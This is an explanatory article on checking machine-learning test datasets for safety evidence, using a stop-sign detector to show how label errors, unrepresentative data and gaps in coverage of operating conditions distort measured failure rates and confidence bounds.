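# Checking test datasets for machine learning: label faults, outliers and distribution differences in safety evidence

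## Why a measured failure rate depends on the test data

A learned component of a system gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data, rather than from rules that people wrote. To build one that recognises road signs, engineers collect photographs, people label each photograph with the sign it shows, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. In a self-driving car, other software uses the component's answer to decide whether to brake.

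Testers check ordinary software against a specification, a document that sets out what the program must do, but a learned component has no complete specification. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) gives one reason: for most inputs nobody knows the expected output in advance, which software testers call the oracle problem. For example, no one can list every picture of a stop sign that a camera might take, including those where the sign is half hidden by a branch or has the sun behind it. Developers therefore keep a sample of labelled items out of development, run the finished component on them and count the wrong answers. These items are the test dataset, and the answer recorded for each one is its reference label (many authors say "ground truth").

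A requirement on a learned component has to be stated as a probability. Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, give the example of a component that detects stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%. Existing safety standards set no probabilistic targets for software, because software can give the same answer every time it receives the same photograph. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, still think a probabilistic target makes sense for a learned component. Some faults will almost certainly remain in it, and its inputs depend on chance, since nobody knows which sign the car will meet next. The failure rate is the share of those inputs on which the component goes wrong.

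Before the car is on the road, there is no accident record, but the developer still has to persuade somebody (a regulator, a certifier, the company's own safety board) that the failure rate is low enough. Developers usually do this with a safety argument, also called a safety case or an assurance case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as evidence together with a defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. The argument is structured as a tree, in which the top claim splits into narrower claims, and these split again until a piece of evidence can settle each one. The numbers used in the argument for the learned component mostly come from a test dataset.

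### The stop-sign example

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a component that detects whether a single camera image contains a stop sign. If it does, the car must stop at the junction. A safety-related failure is a wrong output that could contribute to harm, which in this example means missing a sign that is there. Detecting a sign that isn't there can also cause harm, because a car that brakes for no reason could be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues, who also use stop signs, set a separate limit on these false detections for that reason. Kläs and colleagues leave them out, so every image in their test contains a stop sign.

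Their failure-rate target, chosen for illustration, is 0.002, or one missed sign in 500. Paterson and colleagues sketch how a real target might be derived from the number of stop signs that a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles, the number of signs the car will pass, and the number of frames a video camera delivers of each sign. They require the component to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, which allows a failure rate 25 times as high as 0.002. The two figures are compatible because a car can miss a sign in some frames and still detect it in others, which is not possible when a component must decide from a single image.

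Suppose the test dataset holds 100,000 images. A rate of 0.002 corresponds to 200 missed signs, but Kläs and colleagues would approve a component only if it missed fewer than 149.

The difference comes from luck in the draw. Take a component whose true failure rate is exactly 0.002 and test it on many different random sets of 100,000 images. The number of misses, X, will vary from set to set. If each image is an independent trial, X follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k misses or fewer is

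P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = k,

where n is the number of images, p is the true failure rate and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. With n = 100,000 and p = 0.002 the average is 200 misses and the standard deviation is about 14. Roughly half of all test sets would show 200 misses or fewer. Even a component with a true rate of 0.0021, which is over the limit, would slip under 200 about a quarter of the time. As a safety check, that is close to tossing a coin.

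The confidence level limits how often this mistake may happen. Kläs and colleagues set it at 0.9999, so a component at the limit may pass by luck in at most one test set out of 10,000. The highest acceptable number of misses is the largest k for which P(X ≤ k) is at most 0.0001. This probability is 0.000095 for 149 misses and 0.00013 for 150. The exact maximum is therefore 149 misses, so "fewer than 149" is stricter by one miss. Components with a failure rate above 0.002 are even less likely to pass, so it is enough to check one exactly at the limit.

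The same formula can be reversed to give an upper bound, which is the highest true failure rate that remains plausible at the chosen confidence level after a given number of misses. The bound is just under 0.002 after 149 misses and about 0.0026 after 200. A developer who counts 200 misses has measured a rate of 0.002 but can only claim that the true rate is at most 0.0026, which does not meet the target.

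The gap between 149 and 200 arises because the test uses only a sample, and it is proportionally larger for smaller samples. With 10,000 images the developer could accept 5 misses, where the naive count would be 20. With 4,600 images or fewer, even zero misses would not be enough. The 99.99% confidence level means that the procedure rarely passes a component that is over the limit. It is not the probability that this particular component is safe.

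### Three things the calculation takes for granted

The binomial bound accounts only for chance in sampling. If the test dataset has some other fault, adding another 100,000 images of the same kind will only narrow the margin of error around a wrong estimate. Kläs and colleagues name three properties the data must have. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, trace these properties to what statisticians require of a random sample, namely that its items are independent of one another and all come from the same distribution.

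The test items must be unseen, meaning that nobody used them to train or tune the component. If frames from one drive past a junction end up in both the training data and the test dataset, the component can learn to recognise the junction and will then miss fewer signs in the test than on roads absent from its training data.

The test items must also represent the conditions of use, which are the inputs and circumstances the component is meant for. If the photographers took pictures only on dry summer days, a component that cannot recognise snow-covered signs may pass the test easily and then start to fail when it snows.

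This is in some tension with the advice of Paterson and colleagues, who want the data for the final check to over-represent difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. That is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the plain failure rate on such a set does not estimate the rate on the road, so it should not be put into the binomial formula as if it did.

Finally, the reference labels must be correct. If an annotator missed a half-hidden stop sign and recorded "no stop sign", a component that misses the same sign is scored as correct.

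Kläs and colleagues doubt that many projects can fully meet these conditions. From their experience and discussions with practitioners, they judge that in most real settings, data whose remaining faults could be ignored would cost far more than is reasonable. They propose quantifying the shortfall and lowering the number of allowed misses to account for it. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the limit drops from fewer than 149 misses to fewer than 64. A further deduction covers use outside the intended conditions.

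### Why a fault in test data is different from a fault in training data

Wrong labels in training data usually make the component worse, but the damage shows up when the component does poorly on a sound test dataset. Wrong labels in the test dataset change only what people believe about the component, and there may be no later check before deployment to catch the error.

Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, separated the two effects by experiment. They trained five common kinds of classifier on three tables of real or realistic records, covering bank loans, phone customers and a health survey, and damaged the training data, the test data, or both. They scored the classifiers by F1, which counts both false alarms and misses. With up to 20% of the training labels flipped, most of the classifiers lost no more than 10%. With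 20% of the test labels wrong, the score understated the classifiers' real performance by up to about 10%. At higher levels of damage, some classifiers scored below a baseline that ignores the input, and a developer who trusted that result would have rejected a sound model.

When both the training and test data had faulty labels, scores fell at first, then began to rise again once the share of wrong labels passed a certain point (half, where there were two possible answers). The most likely explanation is that the classifiers had learned the same wrong answers that the test labels contained. A real project is unlikely to have half its labels wrong, but wrong answers can be scored as correct with fewer faulty labels if the faults in the training and test data follow the same pattern.

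The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on which items carry them. Suppose that annotators marked 500 no-entry signs as stop signs among the 100,000 images. A component that correctly reports no stop sign in any of them collects 500 misses and fails, however good it is. If the annotators instead overlooked 100 small, half-hidden stop signs, and the component overlooks the same 100, those misses are not counted. A component that misses 220 signs in all will then show only 120 misses and pass, although its true failure rate is about 0.0022. For a safety argument, the overlooked signs are the greater worry. They are also the more natural kind of fault, because what is hard for a person to see is often hard for the component too. Kläs and colleagues likewise refuse to assume that the component fails equally often on well-labelled and badly labelled items.

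*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. That is more than sixteen times the failure-rate target in the stop-sign example. The faults were mostly systematic. In the image sets studied more closely, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so on the mislabelled items they scored better against the original labels and worse against the corrected ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of mislabelled items rose by 6%, and anyone choosing between them by the original labels would then pick the less accurate model.

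Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known image collections, two of them street scenes, and scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%. One detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and correctly naming objects, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. Annotators' mistakes don't explain the whole drop. Much of it arose because KITTI's makers had marked some regions as "don't care" and ignored objects there, whereas Penquitt and colleagues counted them. Still, a car has to cope with whatever is in those regions, and the old labels do little to train a detector to find it. On Cityscapes, the other collection of street scenes, the same detector's score rose from 38.2 to 42.5.

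Penquitt and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same across the four collections, although one detector moved from fourth place to first on KITTI. A stable ranking may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better. But a safety argument depends on the measured failure rate, not the ranking, and that rate changed between collections.

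### The stages of a dataset's life

A test dataset can go wrong at several stages, and the checks on it also belong at different stages. Jöckel and colleagues divide a dataset's life into five: specification, construction, analysis, testing and operation.

Specification defines what the data must be like. For the stop-sign component, that might mean images from public roads in Germany, including some taken at night and in rain. Construction is collecting and preparing the images. Analysis is looking for weak points to repair. In the paper's worked example, a program flags labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks them and corrects them where necessary. Testing follows the repairs and estimates how many weak points are left, so that the calculation of the component's failure rate can allow for them. Operation is using the dataset for its purpose, which for a test dataset means running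 the component on it and counting the misses.

The names are easy to confuse because Jöckel and colleagues had already used the same five in 2021 for stages in the component's life. "Testing" a dataset means examining the data, which doesn't require a component. A test dataset is in "operation" while the component is still in "testing", well before any car with that component drives on a public road.

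Analysis and testing are easy to confuse because both involve people looking at labels. A team that corrects every wrong label it finds improves its dataset but still does not know how many wrong labels remain, and the stricter allowance of 64 misses depends on that number.

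## Setting requirements for the test data

The number of misses a developer may accept depends on how many reference labels are wrong, so someone has to decide how many wrong labels are tolerable, preferably before collecting the photographs. This decision is a dataset requirement, which is a checkable statement of what the test dataset must contain or satisfy. One example is "At most one label in 1,000 is wrong", which a dataset can fail. "The images should be representative and well labelled" is too vague to be a requirement, because two reviewers could check the same 100,000 photographs and disagree about whether they meet it.

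### From the junction to the dataset

The hazard in the stop-sign example is a car that enters a junction at speed because its software missed the sign. Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements for their sign detector from this hazard. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and it must not report a non-existent stop sign in 1% or more of frames. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign on a motorway exit does not apply to cars that stay on the motorway.

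Paterson and colleagues then combine all three requirements into one requirement on the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1, and missed signs, false detections and inaccurately located signs all lower it. This step needs the closest checking because good results on one kind of error can make up for poor results on another, so two detectors that both score 0.90 may miss quite different numbers of signs. They therefore expect the developer to show that a model meeting the threshold also meets all three original requirements.

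The component described by Kläs and colleagues is easier to handle because it gives one yes-or-no answer per image, so its requirement is a simple failure rate of at most 0.002. The requirements on the dataset follow from the assumptions of the binomial calculation. The table below continues this chain of requirements. Its thresholds are illustrative, although the first two fit the numbers in the example.

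| Dataset requirement | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is large enough | Number of different images of stop signs | At least 100,000 | A count, after removing copies |
| The labels are correct | Label-fault rate (upper bound at 99.99% confidence) | At most 0.001 | A second check of a random audit sample |
| The images match the conditions of use | Gap between the share of night images and the share of stop signs that cars meet at night | At most 2 percentage points | Time stamps and driving records |
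| The images are unseen | Number of junctions in both the training data and the test dataset | 0 | A comparison of GPS positions |

The hazard limits how high the label-fault threshold can be, because the label-fault rate is subtracted from the failure-rate target of 0.002. With one wrong label in 1,000, this leaves 0.001, for which the binomial formula gives the stricter limit of fewer than 64 misses. At a label-fault rate of 0.002, the subtraction leaves zero, and no component could pass, even with zero misses. A workable threshold therefore has to be well below 0.002.

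Setting a lower limit on the share of wrong labels costs money because people have to recheck more images. To show with 99.99% confidence that at most one label in 1,000 is wrong, they have to recheck about 9,200 randomly chosen images and find no faults. About 3,000 would be enough at 95% confidence, but then the doubt about the labels (5%) would be far larger than the doubt due to chance in drawing the test data (0.01%).

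The row on conditions of use needs more detail. Paterson and colleagues list six features across which their detector must maintain its score: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Spreading 100,000 images evenly would give about 58 per combination.

### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

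*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset lifecycle recommended by ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Engineers draw this lifecycle as a V. On the left side, the team writes the requirements, designs the dataset (the cameras, the places, the amount of simulated material and the information to record with each image), and then collects and labels the data. On the right side, the team verifies and validates the dataset, and each check refers back to a step on the left. Maintenance continues after the car is on the road, because streets and cameras change.

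Verification checks the dataset against its written requirements, while validation checks whether the dataset suits its purpose. For example, a requirement might be that at least 10% of the images show signs at night. A dataset with 12% passes verification. But if all the night images come from one brightly lit town centre, and the car will also drive on unlit country roads, the dataset should fail validation, and the team has to rewrite the requirement.

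The team first maps each safety requirement on the AI system, and each part of the conditions of use, to something the dataset must contain. It then derives further requirements from the properties that ISO/PAS 8800 names for safe datasets: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data are still current), traceability and verifiability.

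Abbaspour and colleagues looked for documented evidence of these properties in four public collections of real driving data: KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X. All four had explicit evidence of some properties, such as integrity and traceability. None had more than partial evidence of accuracy, which here meant documented rules for annotators, quality checks or a measured rate of label errors. This gap matters in practice because Penquitt and colleagues added many objects when they relabelled KITTI. A developer who reuses a public collection as a test dataset will probably have to produce the evidence about its labels from scratch.

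### Looking for faults before they happen

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analyses of the requirements, design and implementation to identify which faults to expect in a particular dataset, because a team cannot learn this from a list of properties. Abbaspour and colleagues discuss four methods that engineers already use for other safety-critical systems.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group takes each statement about how the dataset should be and applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to it. Applying "no" to "the dataset contains stop signs at night" leads to a dataset without night images. Abbaspour and colleagues give the same fault for pedestrians. The method is systematic, but it relies on the participants' judgement. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) describes a case from 2020 in which the facilitator noticed that a group using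 the Club's own guidewords had overlooked several ways the system could fail. For instance, the group had considered that the system might reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from a bad event to its causes. Abbaspour and colleagues trace a hazard back to a lack of pedestrian examples, which mainly concerns training data. For a test dataset, a more useful starting event is "an unsafe component passes the test". Its possible causes include luck in sampling, test images that the developers had already used, missing driving conditions, and wrong labels that match the component's mistakes. Tracing the wrong labels back further leads to small, half-hidden signs that both the annotator and the component overlook.

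Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The team takes one part or working step at a time and asks how it could fail and what would follow. Suppose annotators view the photographs at reduced size. A distant stop sign may shrink to a few pixels, and the annotator records "no stop sign". If the model also fails to detect the sign, the test does not count this as a miss. The team can address this with a simple requirement for a minimum display size. However, FMEA can overlook faults that arise only when two things go wrong together.

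System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, examines decisions and the information they are based on. Here the decision is the safety board's approval of the component, and the information is the test result. Approval would be unsafe if the car maker had switched to a different camera after the photographers finished, because the result would describe images that the car no longer produces. An analysis of the labelling steps would not reveal this fault, since there is nothing wrong with the photographs or labels. A drawback of STPA is that it generates many scenarios, which somebody has to rank.

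### Why counting is not enough

Abbaspour and colleagues also write three example requirements. The first is that the real-world test dataset contains at least 2,200 frames. The second concerns training and validation data for a model that assigns each part of an image to a class such as "pedestrian": there must be at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. The third limits how much of a pedestrian may be hidden to 70%. For the second and third they made up cases on both sides of the threshold, among them these:

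| Requirement | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 images, all annotated | 11,000 images, all annotated | Pass |
| | 9,000 images, all annotated | Fail |
| | 11,000 images, 9,500 annotated | Fail |
| Pedestrians at most 70% hidden | 70.0% hidden | Pass |
| | 70.1% hidden | Fail |
| | 70.0% on record, but the annotation is wrong | Fail |

These requirements are better than "well labelled" because a program can check them whenever someone adds data. In the third case, the program would catch 1,500 images that never reached an annotator.

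Counting images or annotations does not check whether the labels are right. A dataset of 11,000 images in which every annotation was wrong would pass the second requirement. Only one of the paper's thirteen cases, the last in the table, involves a wrong annotation, and the testers know about that fault from the start, whereas in a real dataset somebody has to find it first.

Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to trace each dataset requirement back to a requirement on the AI system, but they do not give one for this example, so it is unclear where the figure of 2,200 frames comes from. For the stop-sign component, 2,200 frames would be too few. With no misses, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99.99% confidence would be about 0.0042, more than twice the target of 0.002. At 95% confidence it would be 0.0014, which meets the target, but a single miss would push it above 0.002. These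 bounds assume that the images are independent, and neighbouring frames of a video are not.

As written, the third requirement would be met by a dataset containing just one pedestrian who is at most 70% hidden. The test cases instead treat 70% as a limit for every pedestrian. If a test dataset follows that limit, the component is never tested on pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden, so the result supports no claim about them.

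Abbaspour and colleagues also suggest having experts guess likely errors, such as a model mistaking shadows for obstacles, and adding simulated images of such cases to the test data. Developers may well find a real weakness this way, but these images, like other deliberately difficult cases, need a separate score.

### Which qualities the requirements should cover

Paterson and colleagues' assurance method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson define all four in *Sufficiency of training data* and apply them to both training data and the data for the final check.

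Relevant data matches the setting where the system will be used. A collection of German road signs is not relevant for a system that will drive in the UK. A complete dataset contains suitable combinations of features from across the conditions of use. If every snowy image came from the same village, the dataset would be incomplete. Sensor errors, wrong labels, and mistakes in the software that collects and prepares the images all make a dataset less accurate. Balance depends only on how many samples the dataset itself has of each class or feature, compared with the others.

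For a test dataset, balance can conflict with the need to represent real use. Suppose that 2% of the stop signs a car meets are in snow, and that the component misses 5% of those and 0.1% of all others. Its failure rate on the road is 0.00198, just inside the target. On a dataset in which half the images show snow, the same component would have a failure rate of 0.0255, nearly 13 times as high. Someone would have to reweight that figure before it could go into the safety argument. Japan AISI, in its *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026), likewise separates balance from representativeness, because real-world data do not always spread evenly over the categories. (Japan AISI is the country's AI Safety Institute, a government body.)

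A longer list comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. The final draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2, the part on measures in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has 23 characteristics in four groups:

- characteristics of the data themselves, such as accuracy, completeness and currentness;
- characteristics of the system that holds the data, such as availability;
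- characteristics of both, such as traceability and precision;
- additional characteristics, among them balance, relevance, representativeness and similarity.

In this standard, a measure is a number that a formula produces from simpler quantities. For example, a team could measure completeness by dividing the number of images with a recorded weather condition by the total number of images. A measure becomes a requirement when the organisation adds an acceptance criterion. ISO/IEC allow this criterion to be quantitative or qualitative, but only a quantitative one settles in advance what counts as failure.

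Sources define the names of data qualities differently. Ashmore and colleagues use accuracy to cover labelling errors. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's table of 24 data properties, data are accurate if they have enough detail for their use, and correctness comes under integrity. The same document's glossary defines accuracy as closeness to the true value. A supplier who promises "accurate" images might therefore mean only that the resolution is high enough. Naming the fault itself in the requirement is safer, as in "the share of images whose reference label is wrong".

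### Why the thresholds come before the score

Suppose the component must miss fewer than 149 signs to pass, but it misses 155. The engineers look at the 155 images and find ten in which a branch hides more than half of the sign. They argue, plausibly, that the component isn't meant to detect such signs, and they remove the ten images. The component now passes with 145 misses.

If the team had adopted this rule before the test, it would have removed every image with a heavily hidden sign, including those the component got right. With 3,000 such images in the dataset, the component would still fail, with 145 misses among the remaining 97,000 images, because the limit for the smaller dataset is about 143. Removing only missed images also lowers the confidence level. If engineers can always find ten misses to discard, the effective limit is 159, and a component exactly at the target will pass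 about 15 times in 10,000 instead of at most once.

People may also be tempted to adjust the thresholds for the dataset. A component that misses 50 signs passes if the label-fault rate is 0.001 but fails if it is 0.0012, because the limit on missed signs then drops to 48. Auditors who know the score also know which label-fault rate would let the component pass, and they often have to use judgement to decide whether a patch of red behind a branch counts as a stop sign. The rules for annotators, the reasons for excluding an image and the acceptable label-fault rate therefore all need to be set and dated before the component is first scored. Japan AISI put the definition of the required quality level in the planning stage, before anyone acquires data.

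If a team discovers afterwards that a requirement was a mistake, it can change the requirement and test the component on new images.

### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines testing data as data for independently evaluating a system to confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market. Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk systems must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, required error-free datasets without qualification. Hardly any large dataset could have met that requirement, given the label errors that Northcutt and colleagues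 found in widely used test sets.

Article 10 does not specify an acceptable error rate. Article 9 requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but lets them choose the thresholds.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Cars and aircraft, however, come under separate EU legislation. Article 10 does not bind their makers directly, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for them. A developer of a stop-sign component will therefore get more practical help from ISO/PAS 8800 than from Article 10.

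In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in aviation. EASA expects applicants to write data quality requirements that cover the origin of the data, the annotation process, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the test dataset from the development data. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these broader principles, test data should be independent of training data, datasets should represent the intended patients, and developers should use the best available methods to establish the reference labels.

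The two documents from 2026 are not specific to one industry. The guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, is stricter. Developers who claim conformance with it must link risks to particular data, verify every data safety requirement and assign assurance levels, which set how rigorous the evidence has to be. Japan AISI's handbook is non-binding and contains procedures and checklists. One of its checkpoints for accuracy is that the error rate lies within "acceptable thresholds", but it gives no numbers. Japan AISI also advises against pursuing perfection, since quality above the target costs extra.

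### Many qualities, few thresholds

An engineer who has worked through all of this may still not know whether a 3% label error rate is too high. This is a serious objection, because developers who set their own thresholds can choose ones their dataset already meets and then truthfully report that it satisfies every requirement.

Thresholds are usually said to depend on the hazard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. The developer first sets an overall criterion, such as adding no more risk than a competent human driver, then breaks it down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Medicine follows a similar pattern. *Medical devices — Guidance on the application of ISO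 14971* adds advice on data and model testing but leaves the general requirements for managing risk unchanged.

The stop-sign numbers support the reply. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a failure-rate target of 0.05 drops only slightly, to 0.049. The same label-fault rate halves a target of 0.002 and makes a target of 0.0005 impossible to demonstrate. No single figure in a law or standard could suit all three targets.

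Current knowledge also limits what the requirements can specify. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes from a survey that it remains unclear how biases, shifts in the data and poor data quality affect safety. That is a good reason to be cautious about thresholds for training data, whose faults affect driving only through a model that nobody fully understands. It is a weaker reason for caution about test data, because the effect of wrong labels on the allowed number of misses can be calculated, at least if one assumes the worst about which labels are wrong.

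The reply therefore explains why the numbers are missing, but not why no method is given. Whatever the hazard, a regulator could require every developer to estimate the label-fault rate, state the confidence level and lower the number of allowed misses accordingly. Article 10 and the Japanese guidebook do not require this. The Safety-Critical Systems Club comes closer, because it requires developers to identify each data safety requirement they do not fully meet and justify the shortfall.

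## Covering the conditions of use

A test dataset of 100,000 correctly labelled stop-sign images can still contain almost none taken in snow. The overall failure rate won't reveal the gap, because a handful of snowy images barely affects it. Someone therefore has to check separately that every condition that matters occurs in the dataset often enough to support a claim about it.

### Listing and recording the conditions

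The list starts from the written conditions of use. For the stop-sign component, a reasonable first version is the six features that Paterson and colleagues name, including rain and damage on the sign. Each feature needs a fixed set of values, so somebody has to decide where light rain ends and heavy rain begins.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets out steps for covering the conditions of use in aviation. Engineers first merge features that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, provided this hides no difference that matters for safety. They then remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. Finally, they divide each remaining feature into ranges. Wide ranges can hide gaps in coverage, while narrow ones produce too many combinations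 to test.

The team must then record a value for every feature of each image and store these metadata next to the reference label. The camera can supply the time and position, and a weather archive can supply the rainfall, but a person will usually have to judge how much of the sign is hidden. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* sets the same requirement for medical images, since testers can evaluate a subgroup only if the metadata identify it. An image with no weather record should count as "unknown". If the team counts it as "dry", the table will not show that the information is missing.

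The first check is to count the images for each value. The six features have 21 values in total, so a 21-row table is enough to show whether any condition is missing altogether.

### Counting combinations

A dataset can contain many night images and many foggy images but no images of a foggy night. Checking every full combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 features with three values each make about 3.5 billion combinations. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives this example and proposes checking only pairs or triples of values. The 20 features have 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 triples, apparently because it multiplies by 9 instead of 27.) The six stop-sign features have 1,728 full combinations, but only 183 pairs and 847 triples.

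*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset D as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where t is the number of features taken together, Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that appear in the dataset, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. A dataset with 180 of the 183 pairs has a pair coverage of 98.4%.

Pair coverage takes few images, because an image with six recorded features covers 15 pairs. In a small demonstration, Cheng and colleagues used six features of a road scene, including the weather and the number of lanes. They excluded the one impossible pair, a car in the second lane of a single-lane road. Eleven images, six of them synthetic, covered the remaining 69 pairs. Covering every possible combination of all six features would have taken 72 images.

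Combinatorial testing achieves this saving by assuming that most failures come from interactions between only a few conditions (*TestifAI*, 2026). If a component recognises faded signs at night and faded signs in glare, but not faded signs in glare at night, a dataset with full pair coverage may never expose the problem.

The guarantee also depends on how the team divides the conditions into features. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that alter images and questions together. Suppose a team records the weather as a single feature with values such as "light snow" and "heavy snow". Full pair coverage then requires an image of heavy snow at night. If the team records the kind of weather and its intensity as two features, it can reach 100% without such an image. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the list of features and their values.

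A large dataset can still miss most combinations of operating conditions. Stefani and colleagues applied their method to 1.97 million rows of simulated data for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Their ranges for the operating conditions gave 192,000 combinations, and the data covered 3.36% of them. After they removed encounters that could not lead to a collision, 76,416 combinations remained, and the data covered 2.62% of those. The low figures are unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage, but without the count, engineers could easily have mistaken 1.97 million rows for a thorough test. The program also lists the missing combinations, so engineers know what to simulate next.

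Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it has at least one data point, but they stress that coverage is necessary, not sufficient, for safety. Cheng and colleagues let experts require more data points for important combinations, and the number needed can be calculated statistically.

### How many images a condition needs

A stratum is a subgroup of test items that share a condition, such as all the night images. If the component's true failure rate in a stratum is p, the probability that it fails on none of n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99.99% confidence, the bound is about 9.2/n.

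| Images in the stratum, none missed | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| 4,601 | 0.065% | 0.20% |

If 100,000 images are spread evenly, each full combination of conditions gets only 58. Even if the model made no errors on those 58, its true failure rate for that combination could still be 25 times the target of 0.2%.

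Triples are more manageable. The three features with the most values form 64 triples, so an even spread gives each about 1,560 images, just enough to show a failure rate below 0.2% at 95% confidence if the component misses none. But even a good component, with a true failure rate of 0.05%, has slightly less than an even chance of getting all 1,560 right, and a single miss raises the bound to about 0.3%. A team should therefore plan for more images than the 3/n rule suggests, or set a looser limit for individual strata before the test. The 0.2% target applies to use as a whole, and the overall failure rate can meet it even if some strata exceed it.

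Testing many strata makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. If a team calculates a 95% bound for each of the 21 values, up to about one will be wrong on average. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the team can divide the 5% chance of error by 21. This raises each bound from 3/n to about 6/n, so the team needs about twice as many images to reach the same bound.

These numbers again assume independent images, but 1,500 video frames from one foggy drive may cover fog yet show only a few dozen different signs. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) measures coverage and diversity separately in text datasets, whereas earlier work had combined them under names such as "representativeness".

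### Reweighting the failure rate

Once each stratum has its own failure rate, the team can calculate the rate for any mixture of conditions. Suppose the component fails on 0.1% of day images and 0.6% of night images, and 10% of the test images show night. The failure rate on the test dataset is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 0.15%,

which is below the target of 0.2%. But if 30% of the stop signs that cars meet are at night, the rate in use is

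0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 0.6% = 0.25%,

and the component misses the target. The component and the images are the same in both calculations. Only the weights have changed.

Reweighting cannot help with a condition that is missing from the dataset, because there is no failure rate to multiply. It also assumes that the images within each stratum resemble what the car's camera will record in use. Night images from a single well-lit town centre would not meet this assumption.

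### Where the weights come from

In this example the component meets the target only if at most 20% of stop signs occur at night. A developer could therefore approve it with an estimate of 18% but not with one of 22%. This weight is as much a part of the evidence as the count of misses, so it needs a source. It has to be the share of stop signs encountered at night, not the share of kilometres driven at night, which could be quite different if most night driving is on motorways.

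In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) rank the possible sources. Engineers should use real operating data if they have them, then representative simulations, then a physically justified assumption, and expert judgement or existing standards last. They should record which source they used, and mark the condition as undefined if they have none.

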